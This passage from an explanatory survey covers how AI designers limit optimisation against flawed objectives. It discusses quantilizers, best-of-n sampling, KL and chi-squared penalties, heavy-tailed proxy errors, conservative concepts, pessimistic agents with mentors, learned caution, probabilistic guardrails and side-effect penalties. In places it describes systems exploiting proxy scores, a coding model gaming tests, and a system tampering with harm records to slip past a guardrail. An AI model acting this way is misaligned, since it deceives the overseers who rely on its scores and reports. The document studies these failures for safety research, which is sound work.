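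Aouad and colleagues also tested the predicted growth, using proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion. The peak gold score rose roughly in line with the square root of log *M*. For the smallest proxy, log *M* alone fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They have not tested the law with human preferences or by training a language model. If it holds in those settings, developers should let *K* grow only about as fast as log(*pM*), since optimising harder than the data can support risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

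## Limiting how hard the system optimises

Designers who can't remove the errors from an estimate of human values can still weaken the search that finds them. A tidying robot that chose among a few ordinary ways of clearing a room would probably never consider moving the furniture into the street, even if it would score that plan highly.

An agent with correct beliefs about the errors in U would have no reason to search less hard, because it could correct for them and maximise the corrected score. But a real agent's beliefs will be partly wrong. The 2023 *AISC team report*, written by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, argues that giving the agent further beliefs about its own mistakes would not solve the problem, because those beliefs could be wrong too. The report therefore turns to milder search to cope with whatever the agent has got wrong.

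### Quantilizers

The best-known proposal is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system whose only task is to make money on the stock market. A maximiser takes whichever action it expects to make the most money, even if that action crashes the market. A quantilizer needs both a score and a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a share *q* of the probability, then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

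If *p*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* under the base distribution, the quantilizer takes that action with probability

$$P_q(a) = \begin{cases} p(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top share } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

apart from a small adjustment for an action that falls on the boundary. At *q* = 1 it simply imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only actions the base distribution includes.

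Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that an action does and U fails to count, with *c*(*a*) never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is

$$\sum_a P_q(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{a \,\in\, \text{top } q} p(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

The inequality holds because the sum on the right also includes the harm from all the other actions, which can't be negative. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 therefore does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most 100 times as much. The designers don't have to specify what the harm is, so they don't need a list of prohibitions that the search could work around.

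Suppose a human cleaner would hide the clutter behind the sofa once in 1,000 evenings, and the robot gives that plan its highest score. A maximiser hides the clutter every evening. A quantilizer does it once in 100 evenings at *q* = 0.1, once in 10 evenings at *q* = 0.01, and every evening at *q* = 0.001.

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected U while keeping the same limit on every possible kind of harm. If a rule made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution, all the harm might lie in that one action, and the expected harm would exceed the limit. The best rule therefore makes the highest-scoring actions exactly 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution.

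### Many decisions in a row

If an ordinary person's action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance on each decision. Over 10,000 decisions, the expected number of catastrophes could be as high as one, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance of at least one. If every decision carried the full 1 in 10,000 risk independently, that chance would be about 63 percent, compared with about 1 percent for the person.

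The system could instead quantilize once, over complete plans for all 10,000 decisions. This doesn't improve the figure, since 100 times the person's 1 percent is still 100 percent, but it covers harm that comes from a combination of decisions. In one of Taylor's examples, a trading system buys or sells a share every minute. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. Each trade is as ordinary as a coin toss, but together they could spell out the code of a dangerous AI. Quantilizing each trade separately at *q* = 0.5 lets the system choose every trade, and so write any program. Quantilizing the whole sequence at *q* = 0.5 makes any particular program at most twice as likely as it would be by chance. However, the system can then hardly improve its trading either, because one mild selection is spread over a million decisions.

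*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions with an algorithm that is not fundamentally slower than ordinary optimisation. It assumes that the costs of different decisions are independent in a certain sense, which is not true in the trading example.

### Choosing the base distribution and q

The base distribution has to cover actions rather than outcomes. One of Demski's readers objected that even the best 1 percent of all possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms would be mostly worthless. Demski agreed about the arrangements but replied that a quantilizer draws from actions or plans. Almost every arrangement of the atoms in a living room is rubble or dust, and a person tidying up could not realistically produce most of them. A base distribution over what people do rules these out without anyone having to describe a good room.

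Demski found it appealing that the more certain designers are about the utility function, the more optimisation a quantilizer lets them apply safely. The guarantee makes this precise. If the average hidden harm under the base distribution is at most *k*, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[V] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_q[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

Suppose the base distribution's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The top share *q* then has an average score of 10 − 5*q*, and the guaranteed V is highest when *q* is the square root of *k*/5. If *k* is 0.05, the best *q* is 0.1, which guarantees a V of 9. If *k* is 0.0005, the best *q* is 0.01, which guarantees 9.9. If designers think *k* is 0.0005 when it is actually 0.05, they will pick *q* = 0.01 and get a guarantee of only 4.95, the same as imitation would give.

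MIRI also considers the objection that a system that only needs a certain score might reach it by building a maximiser. A quantilizer avoids this if the base distribution makes handing decisions to a maximiser very unlikely. That protection could be weak if the base distribution came from software engineers, whose work includes building optimisers.

### When quantilizing is the wrong choice

The guarantee assumes that U can overrate an action without limit but can't underrate it by much. Carey examines other cases in *When to use quantilization* (2019). If actions can be far better than U suggests but never more than a fixed amount worse, the best guarantee comes either from maximising U or from imitating people. If the errors have no limit in either direction, only imitation guarantees anything.

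Taylor had a related worry about ordinary actions with enormous distant consequences. Suppose half of a person's everyday choices eventually do 1,000 points of good and the other half do 1,000 points of harm. The average is zero, so imitating the person does no net harm. But if the 1% of actions that score highest on U all come from the harmful half, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does 1,000 points of harm each time it acts.

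Carey (2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line but earned its score by moving right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned its score by leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score in a way the designer doesn't want, by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by copying the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

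The optimiser exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat it every time. The strictest quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and at pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the trained agents only approximate a true quantilizer. A small *q* also leaves little to copy, since 1 percent of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

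### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models already use a very similar method, best-of-*n* sampling, with the model's ordinary answers as the base distribution. An answer can be chosen only if it appears among the *n* samples, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its ordinary probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, but its average score is slightly lower. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, best-of-100 averages 9.90, compared with 9.95 for the quantilizer.

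The KL divergence from the base distribution *p* is the average of log(π/*p*) over the answers the new system π gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-*n*,

$$D_{KL} \;\leq\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | KL divergence at most | Chance of choosing a one-in-a-million answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 1 in 1,000 |
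| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 6 in 100 |

The last row shows the largest *n* that Gao and colleagues used to test their over-optimisation curves. Each tenfold increase in *n* adds only about 2.3 nats of divergence but multiplies the possible harm by about ten, so a small rise in divergence can mean a large increase in risk.

Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on the gain from a given amount of preference data, which suggests when to stop making more attempts at an answer. If 1 percent of possible answers are relevant to a prompt, the limit stops rising at about *n* = 34 attempts with 600 comparisons, and at about *n* = 16,000 with 300,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, more attempts can still turn up rare harmful answers, but they can't raise the limit on the gain.

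Best-of-*n* gives little protection when bad answers aren't rare. Suppose a coding model games the tests in 2 percent of its attempts, and those attempts score highest. Best-of-64 will then choose one of them about 73 percent of the time.

### Penalties in training, and heavy tails

Reinforcement learning limits the search in another way. Instead of capping the number of attempts, developers subtract a penalty from the reward and train the model to maximise

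$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's ordinary probability by e^(U/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A quantilizer can make an answer at most 1/*q* times as likely, but this rule has no such ceiling. Suppose β is 1 and a one-in-a-million answer scores 10 points more than all the others, which are equal. The trained model will give it about 2 percent of the time. If it scores 20 points more, the model will give it 99.8 percent of the time.

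*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely. If the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the base distribution, then for any target score and any divergence limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If the heavy tail comes from errors and V is light-tailed, such policies can score arbitrarily high on U yet end up no better than the original model on V.

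The proof takes a small amount of probability and moves it to answers with enormous scores. Suppose an ordinary answer scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³. Answers above 1,000 then turn up once in a billion. If the new policy gives such answers 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least 10. The divergence is about

$$0.01 \times \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} \approx 0.16 \text{ nats}$$

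or 0.15 after a small correction for the other answers. The same rise in the average is available from answers that score above a million, if the policy gives them once in 100,000 times, and then the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. With a standard normal distribution the trick is hopeless. Scores above 1,000 would be so improbable that giving them 1 percent of the time would take about 5,000 nats.

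Kwa and colleagues proved the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of V. The expected V rises without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided V itself has no upper limit.

Under the theorem, bad policies with low divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training with a fixed β, the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which could still produce a high V. They are more worried about the common practice of holding the divergence at a fixed level. Developers could prevent the failure by capping the reward, but this can introduce a new error. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

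### What the tails look like in practice

Kwa and colleagues used each of two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. One model had 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, had 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The distributions of scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on the random sequences, which were ambiguous.

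Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above the average for the chat model's own texts and was extremely unlikely to occur naturally. A policy that produced this sequence 1 percent of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain about 0.026 points. Best-of-*n* would need about 1.7 million attempts to diverge that far.

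These results are reassuring about the failure the theorem describes, at least for two fairly small models. The researchers could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and they inferred that the errors were light-tailed because the scores were. Light-tailed errors that are independent of V also can't explain the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent of V, since whatever earns an undeserved score may also make an answer worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has.

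### The chi-squared penalty

*Correlated Proxies* starts from the observation that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they are used to seeing. Among human drivers, for instance, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with V under a base policy, and counts it as hacked if optimising it makes V worse than the base policy does. It then proves a lower limit on the improvement in V for a system that stays close to the base policy, as measured by the chi-squared divergence:

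$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_x \frac{\pi(x)^2}{p(x)} - 1$$

A short calculation shows why this measure suits the problem. Scale U and V so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and let *r* be their correlation. V is then *r*U plus an error that is uncorrelated with U and has a variance of 1 − *r*². By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), moving to a new policy can change the average of that error by at most its standard deviation times the square root of χ². Therefore

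$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] \;\geq\; r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/*q* − 1. If U is normally distributed, the guaranteed gains over the base policy are as follows, in standard deviations of V:

| q | Correlation of 0.9 | Correlation of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | **0.39** | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0.04 | −0.20 | **1.44** |
| 0.01 | −1.94 | 1.23 |

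A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 justifies choosing from roughly the top quarter, and one with 0.99 from about the top 3 or 4 percent. A negative figure means only that the calculation can't rule out a fall in V.

The chi-squared divergence also detects the large increases in probability that the heavy-tail theorem relies on. In the earlier example, it is about 100,000 for the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, and about 100 million for the policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. Because it squares the probabilities, it becomes very large when a policy turns a one-in-a-billion answer into a one-in-a-hundred answer.

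Designers still have to know the correlation, and rare errors can distort it without anyone noticing. If one answer in a million has an error of 1,000 standard deviations, it adds as much to the variance of the errors as an error of one standard deviation on every answer. A random sample of 10,000 answers would miss it 99 percent of the time.

*Correlated Proxies* also recommends comparing the situations a system ends up in, not only the actions it takes. If the tidying robot makes one unusual turn through the front door and then moves normally, a penalty on its actions counts only that one odd step, while a penalty on where it spends its time counts the whole day in the street. The researchers tested both kinds of penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar regulation and language-model training. Penalising the distribution of situations and actions led to better true performance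 in all four, and the chi-squared version was less sensitive to the choice of penalty strength than the KL version. But Kwa and colleagues note that their heavy-tail result also applies to a KL penalty on situations.

### What a milder search gives up

A system that stays close to ordinary behaviour is unlikely to succeed at tasks where people almost never succeed. If a person asked to design a cure for a disease would succeed once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 might succeed once in ten million. To make success likely, the designers would have to set *q* near one in a billion, and the limit on hidden harm would then be a billion times the harm expected from the person. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants an AI system to do what people can't. For work that people already do fairly well, such as answering questions or tidying rooms, choosing the best of 20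 ordinary attempts may be enough.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary behaviour does serious harm once in 1,000 decisions, *q* = 0.01 allows it up to once in ten. A language model's ordinary behaviour comes from its earlier training, which may already have taught it to cheat. Retraining on selected answers and then treating the new model as the base weakens the limit further, because two rounds of best-of-100 can make an answer up to 10,000 times as likely as it first was.

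A strong search can also find loopholes in the definition of "mild". The trading system writes a program while staying within its limits on every trade, and the heavy-tailed policies reach any score despite a limit on KL divergence. In both cases the designers' formal measure of restraint differs from the restraint they wanted, just as T can differ from V. The quantilizer resists this better than most designs because it picks at random from a set instead of searching for the best plan that satisfies a constraint. But it still has to rank the actions, and a description such as "run this script" may sound ordinary whatever the script does.

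### Does an agent have to look for the highest score?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, questions whether capable agents need to work this way. In a 2022 dialogue, he considers his wish for his brother to have a good life, though he surely represents his brother's values imperfectly. If any imperfection became disastrous under enough optimisation, a much more intelligent Turner would end up doing things his brother deeply regretted, a prediction Turner finds plainly wrong.

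He accepts that he could bring about such an outcome by rating an enormous number of plans and carrying out the highest-rated one, which might merely look good to him. But he already knows this is a bad way to decide, so he wouldn't use it. On this view, Goodhart's curse is a fault of designs in which one part of the system proposes plans, another part scores them, and the highest score always wins. An agent that cares about his brother has no reason to search for plans that would fool its own judgement.

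Turner also wrote the replies he imagined Yudkowsky would give, without claiming that Yudkowsky would endorse them. One is that evolution built care for relatives into people over many generations, and nobody knows how to build the same thing into a machine. Turner answers that the theory has to explain why this care withstands optimisation, and its origin doesn't explain that. Another is that people don't search hard enough to encounter the worst cases, while an AI system's loose collection of habits will turn into something closer to maximising a single goal. Yudkowsky had made a similar prediction about approval agents.

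Turner's example is good evidence that an imperfect grasp of someone's values doesn't have to end in disaster at human levels of ability. It is weaker evidence about superhuman levels, because it rests on his prediction of his own behaviour, and he later called parts of the presentation somewhat confused. He also leaves open how to train the kind of agent he proposes. Even if a language model never compares a billion plans, reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters towards whatever a reward model scores highly, so an evaluator's errors can shape the agent before it makes any plans. However, the AISC team calculated that a common training method, stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size, hovers around the best solution instead of settling on it, which already makes it a mild optimiser. They only conjecture that the same holds for the more elaborate methods developers use.

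## Keeping to approved cases and asking when unsure

A quantilizer can still pick a harmful plan if people occasionally carry out that plan themselves. Designers could instead restrict a system to kinds of action that people have approved, which is called whitelisting. A whitelist blocks any action the designers forgot to mention, which a list of prohibitions, or blacklist, would allow.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist can block every computer program with a given dangerous behaviour. Anyone can make another program with the same behaviour by adding an instruction that does nothing, so there are infinitely many, and a finite list can't include them all. A finite whitelist blocks every dangerous program as long as none of its entries is dangerous, but it also blocks almost every harmless one.

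### Learning a narrow boundary

A useful whitelist has to cover cases that nobody has approved individually. In the Arbital article *conservative concept*, Yudkowsky suggests that a system should learn a rule that is simple but also admits as few cases as possible. Suppose someone approves the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19, and every number they reject is even. All of the following rules fit these examples.

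| Rule | Numbers from 1 to 1,000 that it admits |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 500 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

An ordinary learner would probably choose the first rule because it is the simplest. Yudkowsky wants something like the second or third. The last rule is the narrowest, but it excludes every new number.

In his main example, an AI has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups need not involve poison. If the designers add a burrito containing botulinum toxin to the rejected examples, the AI may still accept one containing ricin, and after that one containing radioactive iodine. A narrow rule could exclude all three substances because none of the approved burritos contained anything like them.

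The next table applies two invented rules. The simple one is "a filling wrapped in a tortilla". The narrow one also requires every ingredient to have appeared in an approved burrito.

| Burrito | Simple rule | Narrow rule | Would people want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved ingredients in new proportions | Allowed | Allowed | Yes |
| Contains ricin | Allowed | Excluded | No |
| Mushrooms instead of beef | Allowed | Excluded | Yes |
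| Gluten-free tortilla for a customer with coeliac disease | Allowed | Excluded | Yes |
| Approved ingredients, left in a warm kitchen for two days | Allowed | Allowed | No |

The narrow rule excludes ricin without mentioning it, but it also excludes the mushrooms. It allows the spoiled burrito because it defines burritos by their ingredients, not their age. A rule can only be narrow in the features the system uses to describe things, which is why the Lavaland classifier with no label for lava did so badly.

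The boundary also has to apply to actual burritos rather than pictures of them. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) describes a system that learns to put a sandwich in a room using feedback from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button. A printed photograph and a rock of the right weight might satisfy all three. The paper suggests describing the room by whatever best predicts later observations, since moving the camera would reveal that the sandwich was only a photograph. This would not help if the system fed its own sensors a perfect simulation.

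Yudkowsky applies the same idea to plans. A conservative planner would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, even if it could build one with nanomachines. If an unusual step seemed much better than the alternatives, the planner could point it out to the user and wait for approval.

He doesn't consider this a complete solution. An early proposal in AI alignment was to train an AI to produce smiling faces, and a simple concept of a smile might lead it to fill the world with microscopic ones. A conservative concept might require real people who feel pleasure, and a conservative planner might produce that pleasure only with existing drugs, such as heroin. This is closer to what people want, but not close enough. A strong search for the most extreme case inside even a narrow boundary may find something terrible.

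### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that avoids unfamiliar plans without a list of approved ones. It has a mentor, who can be a human or any policy that people already trust. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent repeats four steps:

1. It updates its probabilities for a set of world-models, which are hypotheses about the observations and rewards that its actions will lead to.
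2. It keeps the most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds a number β, such as 0.95.
3. It scores each plan by its expected reward under the worst of these models. Call the highest such score Y.
4. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward X that this mentor would earn in that world. If X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the next action.

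Suppose a cleaning robot can wipe a table with a cloth or try a new solvent. The numbers are invented.

| World-model | Probability | Solvent | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solvent works well | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The solvent leaves streaks | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The solvent ruins the table | 0.08 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Any wiping ruins the table | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The solvent has a higher average than the cloth, 0.75 to 0.59. At β = 0.85 the robot keeps only the first two models and still prefers the solvent. At β = 0.95 it keeps three and prefers the cloth. At β = 0.99 it keeps all four and both plans score zero, so the robot hands over to the mentor.

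The robot may also ask at β = 0.95. If it draws the first world-model and a mentor who would use the solvent, X is 0.9 and Y is 0.6. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the robot then asks 15 percent of the time.

Cohen and Hutter proved a guarantee about any event E that has not happened yet, provided that a program could check for E within certain limits on time and memory. Let μ_E be a world-model that matches the real world exactly, except that all reward stops forever once E happens. If *w*(μ_E) is its prior probability, then

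$$P(\text{the agent is ever the first to cause } E) \;\leq\; \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Until E happens, μ_E predicts everything as well as the true model does, so no evidence can rule it out. As long as the agent keeps μ_E among its models, any plan that would immediately cause E scores zero, and the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it, because the set of models already includes one that penalizes it.

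This requires extreme pessimism. If *w*(μ_E) is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to limit the risk to 1 percent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period in which only the mentor acts would help, because the evidence from it raises the probability of the true model. But that evidence also raises the probability of μ_E and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If E takes 20 extra bits to describe and each bit halves a model's prior, μ_E remains about a million times less probable than the true model, and β must still be about 0.99999999.

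In the long run, the agent also gets at least as much reward as its mentor would, and the probability that it asks falls to zero. It can do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a coin, and heads gives twice as much reward as tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

These results assume that the true world-model is on the agent's list, that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that people can trust the mentor not to cause the harm. They set no deadline for the agent to match its mentor, and the full algorithm requires too much computation to run. The guarantee also covers only the first occurrence of an event, so once the mentor has hidden something behind the sofa, it no longer covers the robot doing the same. Like other worst-case planners, the agent may also avoid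 unfamiliar things that are good.

### Caution that a network learns

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested a practical approach related to this idea. Their agent trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, earning 1 point for a right label and nothing for a wrong one. An eleventh action, which the researchers think of as asking for help, always earned 0.25 points. They then gave the agent pictures of clothing and letters, for which no label was right.

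A single neural network that chose the action with the highest predicted reward asked for help with fewer than 2 percent of the clothing images. Overconfidence about any one of the ten labels was enough to make it choose that label over the small reward for asking. The cautious agent used many networks. It repeatedly drew *N* of them at random and adjusted its choices to do better under the *k* with the lowest predicted rewards. All the networks had learned that asking earns 0.25, but they predicted different digits for a shoe, so asking had the highest worst-case reward.

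With *k* = 1 and *N* = 20, the agent asked for help with 89 percent of clothing images and 68 percent of letters when it decided on each image separately. When it needed one policy for all the clothing images, it asked for help with only 29 percent. The worst networks were then those with the worst average performance across the whole set, so the agent was less protected on any particular image.

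The agents also found less obvious cautious actions, without being told which actions were cautious. In another task they couldn't ask for help, but the stakes varied by label. Choosing "0" gained 1 point if it was right and lost 2/9 if it was wrong, while choosing "9" gained 10 points or lost 11/9. The cautious agents chose lower labels for the unfamiliar images. In a third task, help was available only some of the time, and the cautious agents never tried to use it when it was unavailable.

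The researchers also built a small driving game in which obstacles appeared only beside the road during training. When obstacles appeared on the road itself, the cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer of them, while the others almost always drove at full speed. Some networks had predicted that hitting an obstacle on the road would be as bad as hitting one beside it, and worst-case planning gave those predictions more influence.

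This caution depended on the networks learning that asking for help was reliable. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and used only 1 percent of the digit images, the networks had not yet learned this, so planning for the worst networks no longer made the agent ask more often. The agent also tended not to ask about letters that look like digits, such as *o* and *s*, for the same reason that ensembles of reward models miss errors that their members share. So far, the method works only in small environments where the agent knows what its actions will do and is unsure only about the reward.

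### A limit on the probability of harm

Designers can also have one system plan and another, called a guardrail, block any proposed action that looks too dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm according to the true theory of the world, which the guardrail doesn't know.

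They compare the guardrail's theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The average of the members' risk estimates can be too low, but the highest estimate is never below the true risk because it is at least as high as the right member's. The guardrail leaves out theories that are too improbable so that one absurd theory can't block everything.

It ranks the theories by probability and keeps a theory if it accounts for at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Suppose it has three theories about some action:

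| Theory | Probability | Share of the running total | Estimated risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.3 | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| C | 0.2 | 20% | 40% |

The average risk is 8.1 percent, so a guardrail that blocked actions with an average risk above 10 percent would allow this one. At α = 0.1, the guardrail that uses the highest estimate keeps all three theories and blocks the action, because the highest estimate is 40 percent. At α = 0.3, it drops theory C and allows the action, because the highest remaining estimate is 0.2 percent.

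Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate is at least the true risk at every time and for every action. The data need not be independent, but the true theory must be among those the guardrail considers.

They tested the method in 10,000 runs of a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and the game exploded if a reward was too high, to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. There were 1,024 equally likely possibilities for how the options produced rewards. The theorem therefore gave 95 percent confidence only if α was below about 1 in 20,000, and it guaranteed nothing if α was above about 1 in 1,000.

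The bound was very loose. At low values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk so much that it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. At values close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, so the agent exploded often. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average estimate, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The highest estimate exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guaranteed, but at large values of α this was mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50 percent, the estimate was usually too low, so the experiment supports the proof more than it supports using the method.

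The method could also protect against a system that hides the harm it does. Suppose one theory predicts harm itself, while another predicts only the harm that people record. As long as every record is accurate, both theories fit the evidence, so a cautious guardrail keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the system's first attempt. But once an attempt succeeds, the false records become evidence for the second theory.

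Bengio and colleagues left several problems open, including how to limit overcaution and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have since studied the related question of whether the estimator itself might learn to hide risks. They propose training a predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, so that the consequences of its answers never serve as a reward. A guardrail then compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. If answering raises the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by about 2.3, and a guardrail with a limit of 2 would withhold the answer.

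They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training wouldn't reward that. The proof doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who misuse the predictor. An agent that searched for such mistakes could therefore still get a harmful action past the guardrail. The stage that prepares the training data exists only as a list of requirements.

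### Penalties for side effects

Another way to cover harms that nobody listed is to penalise large changes of any kind. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), relative reachability penalises actions that reduce a system's ability to reach desirable states. For example, a room with three vases has eight possible arrangements of whole and broken ones. Breaking one vase puts half of them permanently out of reach, so a simple version of the method that counts all states equally gives a penalty of 1/2. A cruder rule that checked only whether the robot could restore the original room would not protect the other two vases after that. Relative reachability still does, but the added penalty shrinks to 1/4 for the second vase and 1/8 for the third.

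Attainable utility preservation extends this idea from states to goals. Designers choose *n* auxiliary goals and calculate how well the system could still achieve each one after an action, compared with doing nothing. In its basic form, the system maximises

$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where *R* is the reward for the task, *Qᵢ* is how well the system could do on auxiliary goal *i* from then on, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one of four auxiliary goals needs an intact vase, and breaking the vase lowers its score from 1 to 0. If λ is 8, the penalty is 2 points, so the robot won't break the vase to save a step worth 1. If λ is 2, the penalty is half a point, and it will.

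Alex Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that this worked in simple environments even when the auxiliary goals were chosen at random. The agents completed their tasks and avoided side effects, although nobody had specified what counted as a side effect. Turner argues that a system should preserve its ability to pursue other goals because its designers expect to correct a faulty reward later, and the correction is useless if the system has already made the right goal impossible to achieve.

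Both penalties measure what the system can still do, which may differ from what people care about. The tidying robot can push clutter behind the sofa at almost no penalty because it could easily pull everything out again. It could also lock the household's papers in a cupboard that only it can open. The family could no longer reach their passports, but the robot's own options would barely change. These penalties are another kind of patch. They replace a list of forbidden effects with a formula for measuring them, and the search can still find harms that the formula misses.

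*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* addresses how to choose λ. Its method adjusts the penalty's strength during use and guarantees a limit on how often violations occur, though the value of that guarantee depends on how well violations are defined.

### When caution stops the system

A common objection to all these methods is that a system cautious enough to be safe will do almost nothing, so its operators will make exceptions and the search will find those. The first part has some theoretical support. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* also proves that no algorithm can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour without blocking some harmless ones. The proof doesn't establish how much useful work operators would lose, and they could allow only kinds of program that are easy to check. But the harm bound stopped nearly all useful work at its safest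 settings, and Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

This objection is much weaker for routine work than for work that requires something new. The most cautious agents in *Learning to Be Cautious* labelled at least 96.9 percent of ordinary digits correctly and asked for help with fewer than 2 percent of them. Their caution depended on how much their networks disagreed, and the networks agreed about familiar images.

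Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance if a robot freezes while carrying a pan of boiling water. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) proposes a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a safe one instead of refusing. The paper defines a safe set, which contains every situation from which some policy could avoid failure forever. As long as the system stays inside this set, the guardrail can always choose a safe action. The safe set still depends on how the designers define failure.

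The second part of the objection is harder to answer, because every method has a setting that impatient operators can relax.

| Method | What it can exclude without a list | How operators relax it | What may get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative concept | Cases unlike the approved ones | Approve more varied examples | Bad cases that the wider rule admits |
| Pessimistic agent | Events without a precedent | Lower β | Events that only improbable models treat as bad |
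| Learned caution | Cases on which networks disagree | Raise *k* relative to *N* | Unfamiliar cases that most networks overrate |
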